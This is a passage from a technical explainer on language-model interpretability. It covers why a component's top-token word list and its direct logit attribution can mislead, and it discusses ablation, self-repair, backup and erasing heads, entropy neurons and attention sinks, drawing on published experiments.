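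Random vectors show how often a reader finds a theme by accident, and a random model shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the text. Neither control shows whether a description fits the particular component it was written for. A judge can test that by using only the description to pick out the component's effects from those of other components.

### Words that a neuron pushes down

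Even a coherent list of top words can mislead about whether a neuron promotes or suppresses them, because a negative activation reverses the effect. This hardly matters in GPT-2, whose activation function never falls below about −0.17, so a strongly active neuron promotes its top words.

In a gated MLP, the activation is a product of two signals:

mᵢ = (x·gᵢ) · Swish(x·kᵢ)

where gᵢ is a second learned vector and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swish never falls below about −0.28, but x·gᵢ can take any value. If x·kᵢ is 2 and x·gᵢ is −1.5, the activation is −1.5 × 1.76 = −2.64. If "coffee" tops the neuron's list with a score of 0.5, the neuron lowers the logit of "coffee" by 1.32, before the final normalisation.

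The sign of the write vector is arbitrary in this design. Reversing the signs of both gᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's output the same on every text but reverses the order of its word list. Training doesn't favour either version, so the many negative activations Oskin found in gated models are unsurprising. Singular vectors have the same ambiguity, because aᵢ and bᵢ can change sign together.

Recording the sign of the activation solves this problem. For one prediction, a researcher can multiply the scores by the actual activation before ranking them. For a general description, they need both ends of the list and separate samples of text for positive and negative activations. The annotator's count of readable neurons above considered only positive activations. Neurons in Gemma-2's gated MLPs can also have negative activations, so the count missed any pattern in the texts that made a neuron strongly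 negative. Most sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because their features can't have negative activations unless a researcher sets them to negative values.

### Matching descriptions to effects

Geva and colleagues ran one test of prediction. They picked ten write vectors in GPT-2 with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model completed 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's predictions on ordinary text became somewhat worse. When they used an automatic toxicity rating of the top tokens to choose ten vectors, the share fell only to 52.7%. So amplifying ten vectors isn't enough by itself, and the top tokens helped to find the right ones. But people had searched the whole model for the first ten, so the result is weak evidence about a typical list.

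Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested randomly sampled components on a much larger scale: 9,600 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama. A language model, GPT-4o mini, described each one from three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating text:** passages on which the component was most active.
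- **Vocabulary projection:** the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- **Token change:** the tokens whose logits rose or fell most when the researchers amplified the component on 32 random passages. Unlike the projection, this includes the responses of later layers.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For a sparse autoencoder feature, a useless description usually fails, because the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences and a tie doesn't count. A neuron is rarely at exactly zero, so a useless description would pass about half the time.

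In the output test, the researchers amplified the component while the model continued three short prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random components. A judge model read the description and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

For features of Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions from projection passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions from activating text. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed, it recognised the set for about 35% of features when given the projection descriptions. Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test. For the Llama neurons, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions from projection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating text describes what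 triggers a component and projection describes what the component does.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't always hold. The table gives their results for three other sets of features as percentages, with margins of error between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

| Features | Input test, activating text | Input test, projection | Output test, activating text | Output test, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
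| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP outputs | 56.4 | 20.2 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 39.7 | 6.3 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

In two of the three rows, projection did no better than activating text, even on the output test. In the last row it did slightly better, but 38.3% is only five points above guessing. Some of these failures may be due to the test, since MLP features change the stream only a little and are hard to amplify without ruining the text. Projection also did poorly on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

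The sign problem also affects these scores. The describing model received both ends of each list, and the researchers steered components in both directions without separating promoted concepts from suppressed ones. A description that names words the component suppresses could therefore pass.

Combining the evidence worked best, and for Gemma-2 the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 pairs the two descriptions were much the same, and in 23 the projection gave a broader version of the concept in the activating text. In another 23, each described a different side of the component, and in 13 they had no clear connection. One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a researcher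 with only the word list would have called it a war feature.

The word lists also helped find inputs for features that had seemed dead because no text in a large sample activated them. Prompts built from the lists and descriptions activated 62% of such features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP outputs. Most of the activated features responded to a single listed token after the start-of-text marker. Since each feature got up to 1,600 attempts, these results are better evidence that the lists are useful for searching than that any one description was right.

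### Features that detect and features that promote

A single feature can have a coherent list of top tokens that doesn't predict its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B whose top tokens are "PRIMARY", "Primary" and "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The top tokens show which word the feature detects in the input.

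To find out how common this is, they sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and took each one's 20 top tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the prompt "In my experience," and picked out the listed token that now ranked highest. The score is the rise in

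(1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is that token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

Features in the first half of both models typically had high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01. The test is lenient, because a single listed token is enough for a high score. For most of these features, then, the list is almost no help in predicting what amplification does.

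A few features scored high on both counts, and their lists mix two kinds of words. One list has "contact" in many spellings and languages at the top and "lenses" further down. When Arad and colleagues amplified that feature, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly. The feature seems to respond to "contact" and promote a word that often follows it, so the entry that best predicts its effect isn't near the top.

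Filtering features by output score makes steering work better. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is close to circular, because the filter and the test both measure whether amplifying a feature produces its listed words. AxBench, an existing steering benchmark, is a more independent check because it rates whether a steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. In the chat version of Gemma-2 9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

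Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they compare against lower scores that the benchmark's creators published for unfiltered features. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs, the gains are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. Still, measuring a feature's effect on the output clearly worked better than trusting its label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

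### More coherent lists, slightly better predictions

If the plain projection misses part of a feature's effect, adding the missing part should make the reading more coherent and more predictive. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) tried this by passing a feature's direction through a linear approximation of all later layers before projecting it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the plain projection gave fragments such as "resil" and "stru", while the new list began with "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

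A language model rated the coherence of each list of 25 tokens from 0 to 10. Prediction was measured by amplifying each feature after 100 neutral sentence openings, finding the 25 tokens that rose most in rank, and counting how many were on its list.

| Model | Coherence, plain list | Coherence, new list | Overlap, plain list | Overlap, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.87 | 5.95 | 12.6% | 15.2% |
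| Gemma-3 270M | 4.10 | 5.34 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 4.58 | 5.30 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 5.06 | 6.96 | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The overlaps are far above chance, which is 0.05% for GPT-2 small. But even in the best case, about 21 of the 25 most promoted tokens were missing from the list. In Qwen, the new lists looked much more coherent, but the number of correct tokens rose only from 2.1 to 2.3, which is within the margin of error. The test requires the exact token, and words that already rank near the top have little room to rise, so a list could fit the right topic and still score low.

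Lee and colleagues also made lists from the directions that activate each feature, using a similar correction for earlier layers. In Gemma-3 270M, the judge rated these lists the most coherent, at 5.44, but they contained only 1.4% of the promoted tokens. They were not meant to predict the output, and they matched activating inputs far better than the plain lists did. However, a reader cannot tell from a list of related words whether the feature responds to those words or promotes them.

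### Removing a feature

Amplification can push a model into states that never occur naturally, so the opposite intervention is also worth checking. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which should be the easiest to read. For 89% of them, the top projected token was the word that activated them most, compared with 12% for other features. But they found only 364 such features among 294,912 in GPT-2 small.

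The removal test used features whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. It subtracted each feature's contribution wherever the feature was active in a sample of web text, and measured the change in that token's logit. The controls removed random features of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing the selected features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing random ones in 178 of 208 layers.

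This result is partly expected in models that use the same matrix for input and output, because subtracting a vector aligned with a token's unembedding vector lowers that token's logit unless later layers compensate. Cho and colleagues therefore also compared these features with others that were equally well aligned with an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

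The effects were mostly small. For common nouns, which made up half the sample, removal lowered the logit by 0.06 on average and changed it by more than 0.1 for only 13% of features. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52. In Gemma-2 2B, removing a feature from a late layer lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from an early layer. Removing early features mainly disrupted later layers.

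The result also depended on the autoencoder. In Llama-3.1 8B, the token's logit-lens rank at the same layer stayed about the same after 98% of removals, apparently because other features there also promoted it. With one family of autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B, this happened after 71% of removals. A feature's word list can include the right token even when the model can predict it almost as well without that feature.

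## Does a large direct contribution mean that a component matters?

Direct logit attribution leaves out how later components respond to what earlier ones write. So a model's output may hardly depend on a component with a large direct contribution, and may depend on one that has none.

### Two effects that can come apart

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues define a component's total and direct effects through interventions in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Both interventions replace the component's output, for example with zeros or with its output on an unrelated text, and measure the change in a logit or logit difference. The total effect is the change when every later component recomputes its output. The direct effect is the change when all later components are reset to their original outputs, so the replacement can affect the logits only along the residual stream.

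Studies that compare the two usually freeze the scale of the final normalisation as well. The direct effect of deleting a component then equals the contribution that direct logit attribution assigns to it, and any change in the scale counts as part of the model's response to the deletion.

With an early component A and a later component B, the paths look like this:

```
A ───────────────────────────▶ logit difference
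│                                     ▲
└───────────▶ B ──────────────────────┘
```

The direct effect of A includes only the upper path, and the total effect includes both. The table shows three ways B might respond to A. In the table, an effect is positive if removing A lowers the logit difference.

| Case | A adds | B adds with A present | B adds with A removed | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A |
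|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Relays are common early in a model. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

Erasure and backup are very different mechanisms, but they give the same values for both effects. With erasure, the logit difference is 0 with or without A, because B cancels what A wrote. With backup, the logit difference is 2 with or without A, and in the intact model all of it comes from A.

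### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. In their account, a component writes a vector, later components use it, and another component then reads it and writes a negative version. This might free up space in the stream, which many components share.

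To track how much of a written vector b is still present in the stream x, they used the projection ratio:

PR(x, b) = x·b / ‖b‖²

If a head writes (0, 2) and the stream is then (3, 2), the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later head adds (1, −1.8), the stream becomes (4, 0.2) and the ratio falls to 0.4/4 = 0.1, even though the stream vector is longer.

They calculated this ratio for every component on 300 passages of training text. Almost all of the output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0) stayed in the stream until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median ratio fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of what L0H2 had written.

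The outputs of these heads might have pointed opposite to L0H2's output for unrelated reasons. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads copy information from, without changing where the heads attended. With this change, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after the layer 2 heads, so most of the erasure was a response to L0H2. The ratio still fell in later layers, where other components seem to contribute to the erasure.

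Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 and the six erasing heads large contributions that mostly cancel. On 30 further passages, the researchers compared L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions with that of the six heads. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The correlation was −0.70, and for every logit that L0H2 added to the difference, the six heads removed 0.61 on average.

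The researchers then built examples in which L0H2 seems to help the model. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the head's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore), and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token the model's top prediction. For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than the logit for "top". The other prompts were "I went to university at Michigan", a sentence about a Seventh-day Adventist church and the start of a Python method. In all four, L0H2 had a sizeable direct logit attribution to the right answer.

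But this contribution hardly changed when L0H2 received the input from 300 unrelated texts instead. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. The same replacement drastically changed the contributions of the other heads that had contributed most on these prompts.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to the four predictions, but the test with unrelated texts shows only that its contribution isn't a response to the prompt. The head still added those amounts to the stream, and a constant contribution towards "bottom" could decide a close prediction if nothing removed it. The erasure experiments provide the evidence that something does remove it.

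This example comes from one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to make its score high, so it can't show how often direct logit attribution misleads in this way. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push helps on some prompts and hurts on others. They also recommend activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

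### Repair after a removal

McGrath and colleagues found compensation on a larger scale in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and compared it to the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

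For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct contribution, even though removal eliminates that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The researchers then measured every layer's direct contribution again after each removal. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed an earlier attention layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that had been pushing the top answer down also pushed less after the removal. The model therefore showed both the backup and erasure patterns.

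These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the direct effect of the removed attention layer accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Most of that compensation came from MLP layers that stopped lowering the logit. When an earlier attention layer was removed, the remaining attention layers contributed a larger share.

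Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in the names task came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

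self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a helpful head means later components also contributed less to that logit after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was usually partial. Even for the same head, it varied a lot from one token to the next. The model sometimes made up for almost none of the loss and sometimes did better without the head, so a rule such as "the model restores 70%" doesn't apply to individual predictions. A few heads had substantial direct effects with no clear relation to the effect of removing them. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair.

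One mechanism is a change of scale, which doesn't involve any component. Direct logit attribution leaves it out by freezing the normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, so the normalisation makes all the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and its removal enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

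Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the number as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values before averaging. The result also depends on how they remove the head. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, rescaling helped offset the removal on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on 100% when they replaced it with zeros.

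Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference than for a single logit, and later measurements fit this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation examined to the normalisation. However, its experiments mostly reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and reversal need not shorten the vector.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of it. Most were erasing neurons, which push the correct token down and did so less after the removal. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that helped varied with the text. In the 160-million-parameter model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16%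 of the tokens examined.

### Spare parts or released brakes

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it and signals that it is done, and if that head is missing, a later one does the job instead. This would explain why a model has backup heads even though nobody removes its heads during training or normal use. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads from the names task copy names on other text, and that they also copied names in the names task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Yet some heads with specialised jobs, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have any replacement.

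Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups compensate in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups were responsible, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, so other components or the normalisation must have made up for some of the freeze.

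Compensation can also come from components that were working against the answer all along. In the names task, for instance, the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated this release from other kinds of repair with an exact accounting:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

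In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the other components supplied 0.51, and the normalisation supplied the rest.

Gupta and colleagues then compared models from Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but share the same training data. They removed a similar contribution from each model and repeated the test with the outputs of the main responding heads held at their original values. The table gives the results for three of the six sizes, in logits.

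| Parameters | Contribution removed | Actual fall | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the removal, mainly because its suppressing heads then suppressed less. Before the removal, these heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its final value. In the largest model, they lowered it by only 0.2, so weakening their suppression could do little to raise it.

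In the two larger models, the fall with everything frozen is larger than the removed heads' direct contribution. These heads must therefore also have supported other components, so their direct contribution understated their importance. A head can act as a relay and also have a backup, and the total effect combines both.

These results come from one task with template sentences, so they don't show that larger models repair themselves less in general. McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts.

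Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value it would have for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step, they measured the contribution of later components and fitted a straight line:

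contribution = baseline + γλ

The researchers tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. The fitted lines predicted results at steps left out of the fit fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a backup component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Fifty-two of the 68 slopes were negative, which means that those directions helped more as the original signal weakened. One of them, a neuron in Gemma 2, went from lowering the logit difference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 when the researchers pushed the signal far past reversal.

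The lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show whether a component is an eraser or a backup. A head that contributes nothing in the intact model and gradually more as the signal weakens would also give a straight line with a negative slope. To tell the two apart, we need to check whether the component's contribution is negative in the intact model. The sample may also over-represent opponents, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose word lists had words for truth or falsehood at either end.

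Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the "backup heads" in the names task are a mixed group. They measured how much the logit difference fell when they replaced each head's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers disabled.

- Head 10.2 went from 0.05 to 0.31, which fits a spare part.
- Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it had been harmful before it became useful.
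- Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect in both conditions. They seem to copy names alongside the name movers and don't replace them.

### What a small ablation effect means

Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit according to direct logit attribution, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. This could mean that the attribution was wrong, or that the ablation hid a real contribution. Rushing and Nanda concede that it is unclear what the "true effect" of such a head is.

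Philosophers have long discussed the same problem. According to the counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablation experiments usually assume this theory, which has trouble with redundant causes. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. By the counterfactual test, neither rock broke the bottle. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but it still fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Mueller compares backup heads to preemption.

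Overdetermination can arise in a model when a later component saturates. If either of two neurons alone raises that component's activation from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1, removing one neuron lowers the activation by only 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 1. This can't happen in the final sum when the scale is frozen, because two heads that each add 2 to a logit difference add 4 together, and removing either one takes away 2. But overdetermination can still appear if the researcher measures accuracy, since the remaining logit difference of 2 still gives the right answer.

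Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes usually add up in these models, each making a measurable difference. The evidence for redundancy in general is stronger. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, removed a group of components together from models trained to reverse or sort sequences, and found 14 times the damage predicted from removing each component alone.

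As in the rock-throwing example, a small ablation effect may not be enough to dismiss a direct reading. If a backup component would have compensated, the head did supply the 2 logits in the intact run, and the ablation shows only that the model could have made the prediction without it. In erasure, the head wrote its 2 logits but another component removed them, so calling the head a cause of the prediction would be misleading. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find the components that respond to the ablation and check what they contributed in the intact run.

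Many comparisons omit this check. For example, the control heads in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* were dispensable despite their large contributions, but that result doesn't show whether later components erased those contributions, replaced them or never depended on them.

The available measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
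| Direct logit attribution | How much did the component add to the logits in this run? |
| The same, with unrelated input to the component | Does that contribution depend on the prompt? |
| Ablation, with later components free to respond | How well does the model manage without the component? |
| Ablation, with chosen later components frozen | How much did those components compensate? |
| Ablation of several components together | Can one of them stand in for another? |
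| Restoring the component's output in a run on an altered prompt | Can the component produce the effect when the rest of the model lacks the original information? |

The last measure can give very different results from ordinary ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two on the names task, using altered prompts with three unrelated names. Replacing the output of name mover 9.9 in the original run with its output on the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Putting the head's original output into the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Other heads could make up for the loss in the original run, but in the altered run none of them had the right name to copy.

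Restoring components one at a time can also miss ones that matter. Heads that detect the repeated name scored close to zero, because their signal affects the output only if other heads act on it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these two situations as OR gates, where one input is enough, and AND gates, where all inputs are necessary. Removing components one at a time finds AND gates but misses parts of OR gates, and restoring them does the reverse, so the paper combines both methods.

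Testing every combination of components would reveal all redundancies, but there are too many to test. Gong and colleagues propose a shortcut for when the main components are already known. For each remaining head, they measure the effect of removing it with the main components present and again with them missing, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the names task, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. In a broader test on 12 sets of heads, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

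A surprising ablation result can also come from how the researcher ran the ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common programming mistake in which the code zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. This removes part of every head instead of one whole head. On a copying task, the resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

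## What can a component do that its projection does not show?

A component with no useful direct contribution can still affect the output through later components, as relays do. But even a neuron in the last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and the output matrix U, can have an effect that its word list doesn't show.

### Changing the scale

In the four-dimensional worked example, the final vector was (1, 1, 5, 3), the scale ρ was 3 and token A led token B by a margin of 2. Suppose another component writes (8, 8, 0, 0). The unembedding vectors of A and B are zero in the first two coordinates, so this component contributes 0 to both logits. But the final vector becomes (9, 9, 5, 3). The mean of its squared coordinates is 49, so ρ rises from 3 to 7 and the margin falls to 6/7, or about 0.86.

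If A and B were the only tokens, the probability of A would fall from 0.88 to 0.70. A would still come first, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Direct logit attribution would attribute the change to the wrong components. The head's share would drop from 4 to 1.71, and the shares of the embedding and the MLP would each shrink from −1 to −0.43, although all three wrote the same vectors as before.

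Language models contain neurons that work like this, which Gurnee and colleagues named entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons whose write vectors are long but have scores that hardly vary across the vocabulary. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

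To find out where the entropy neurons write, they split U into its 768 singular directions. The singular values drop to almost zero around the 755th direction, so U maps anything written along the last dozen to almost zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, with LayerNorm's scale either free to change or frozen. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with their models without LayerNorm. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium lowered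 entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%, but ablating them in the version without LayerNorm changed neither.

Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model predicts the next token with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and held the neuron near its average from the first occurrence, the entropy on the second fell by up to 70%. Part of the neuron's input comes from induction heads, which continue repeated text by copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) cites this link as a reason to study whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the prompt.

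*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It finds largely the same entropy neurons in both versions, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. But the comparison is based on weights, and the same neuron could still be more active in one version than in the other.

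Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence in a way that the projection shows but that is easy to misread. These token frequency neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies of the training text, not further away as one would expect from the neuron's word list, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency would justify.

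Sparse autoencoders find directions of the same kind. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which researchers had often suspected were by-products of training the autoencoder. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of these features respond largely to the ten directions that U reads most weakly. Their top tokens are usually uninterpretable ones that were rare in the model's training data. Yet one pair of features closely tracks the entropy of the output, and removing the pair's direction lowers that entropy, though much less when the scale is frozen. Other features in the same group hardly affected entropy, so a list of such tokens isn't enough to identify a confidence signal.

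### A place for attention to go

Vectors in weakly read directions can also affect attention. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of singular directions that U reads most weakly in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The experiments pointed away from the initial guess that models use these directions to store general information about a text without disturbing the next prediction.

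Because attention weights sum to one, a head with nothing useful to fetch must still attend somewhere. Many heads put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text, called an attention sink. Since a head copies something from wherever it attends, the vector at the sink should affect the logits as little as possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the marker, almost entirely within the weakest 5% of directions. This vector remains until other components erase it in the last few layers.

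When Cancedda removed these directions from the MLP's output, the model's loss rose sharply. To check whether they also carry information about the text, Cancedda swapped this part of the residual stream between different texts. The swap changed every position except the start marker, whose vector is the same for all texts, and the loss did not rise sharply. It did when Cancedda removed the directions at the start marker alone.

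Without the sink, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with strings such as "The EA, a GS, the E, A". A version that kept the weakest 5% of directions but lost others, including some that U reads more strongly, wrote a normal paragraph about grizzly bears. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 while keeping the sink raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. So how strongly U reads a direction is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it.

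These results come from one model family and a small sample of English text and code. Cancedda also examined other tokens that attract a lot of attention. From about layer 13, these tokens have unusually large parts in the weakly read directions. Those parts don't resemble the vector at the start marker, and it remained unclear whether the tokens serve as additional sinks.

### Acting through later heads

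A component can influence a later head in two ways. It can change where the head attends, for instance by passing on a position, as in the names task. Sun and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph features were mostly in early layers. A component can also supply the content that a later head copies, and the copied vector can then point in quite a different direction from the original.

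Suppose a neuron has write vector v and activation mⱼ at position j, and a later head gives that position the weight aⱼ. Leaving out normalisation, the head passes on

Σⱼ aⱼ mⱼ (vW)

where W is the head's own matrix. The projection of v describes what the neuron writes, but the output receives vW. In the worked example, v = (0, 1, 0, 0) scores 0 for both tokens. If the head's matrix moves the second coordinate to the third, then vW = (0, 0, 1, 0), which scores 3 for A and 0 for B.

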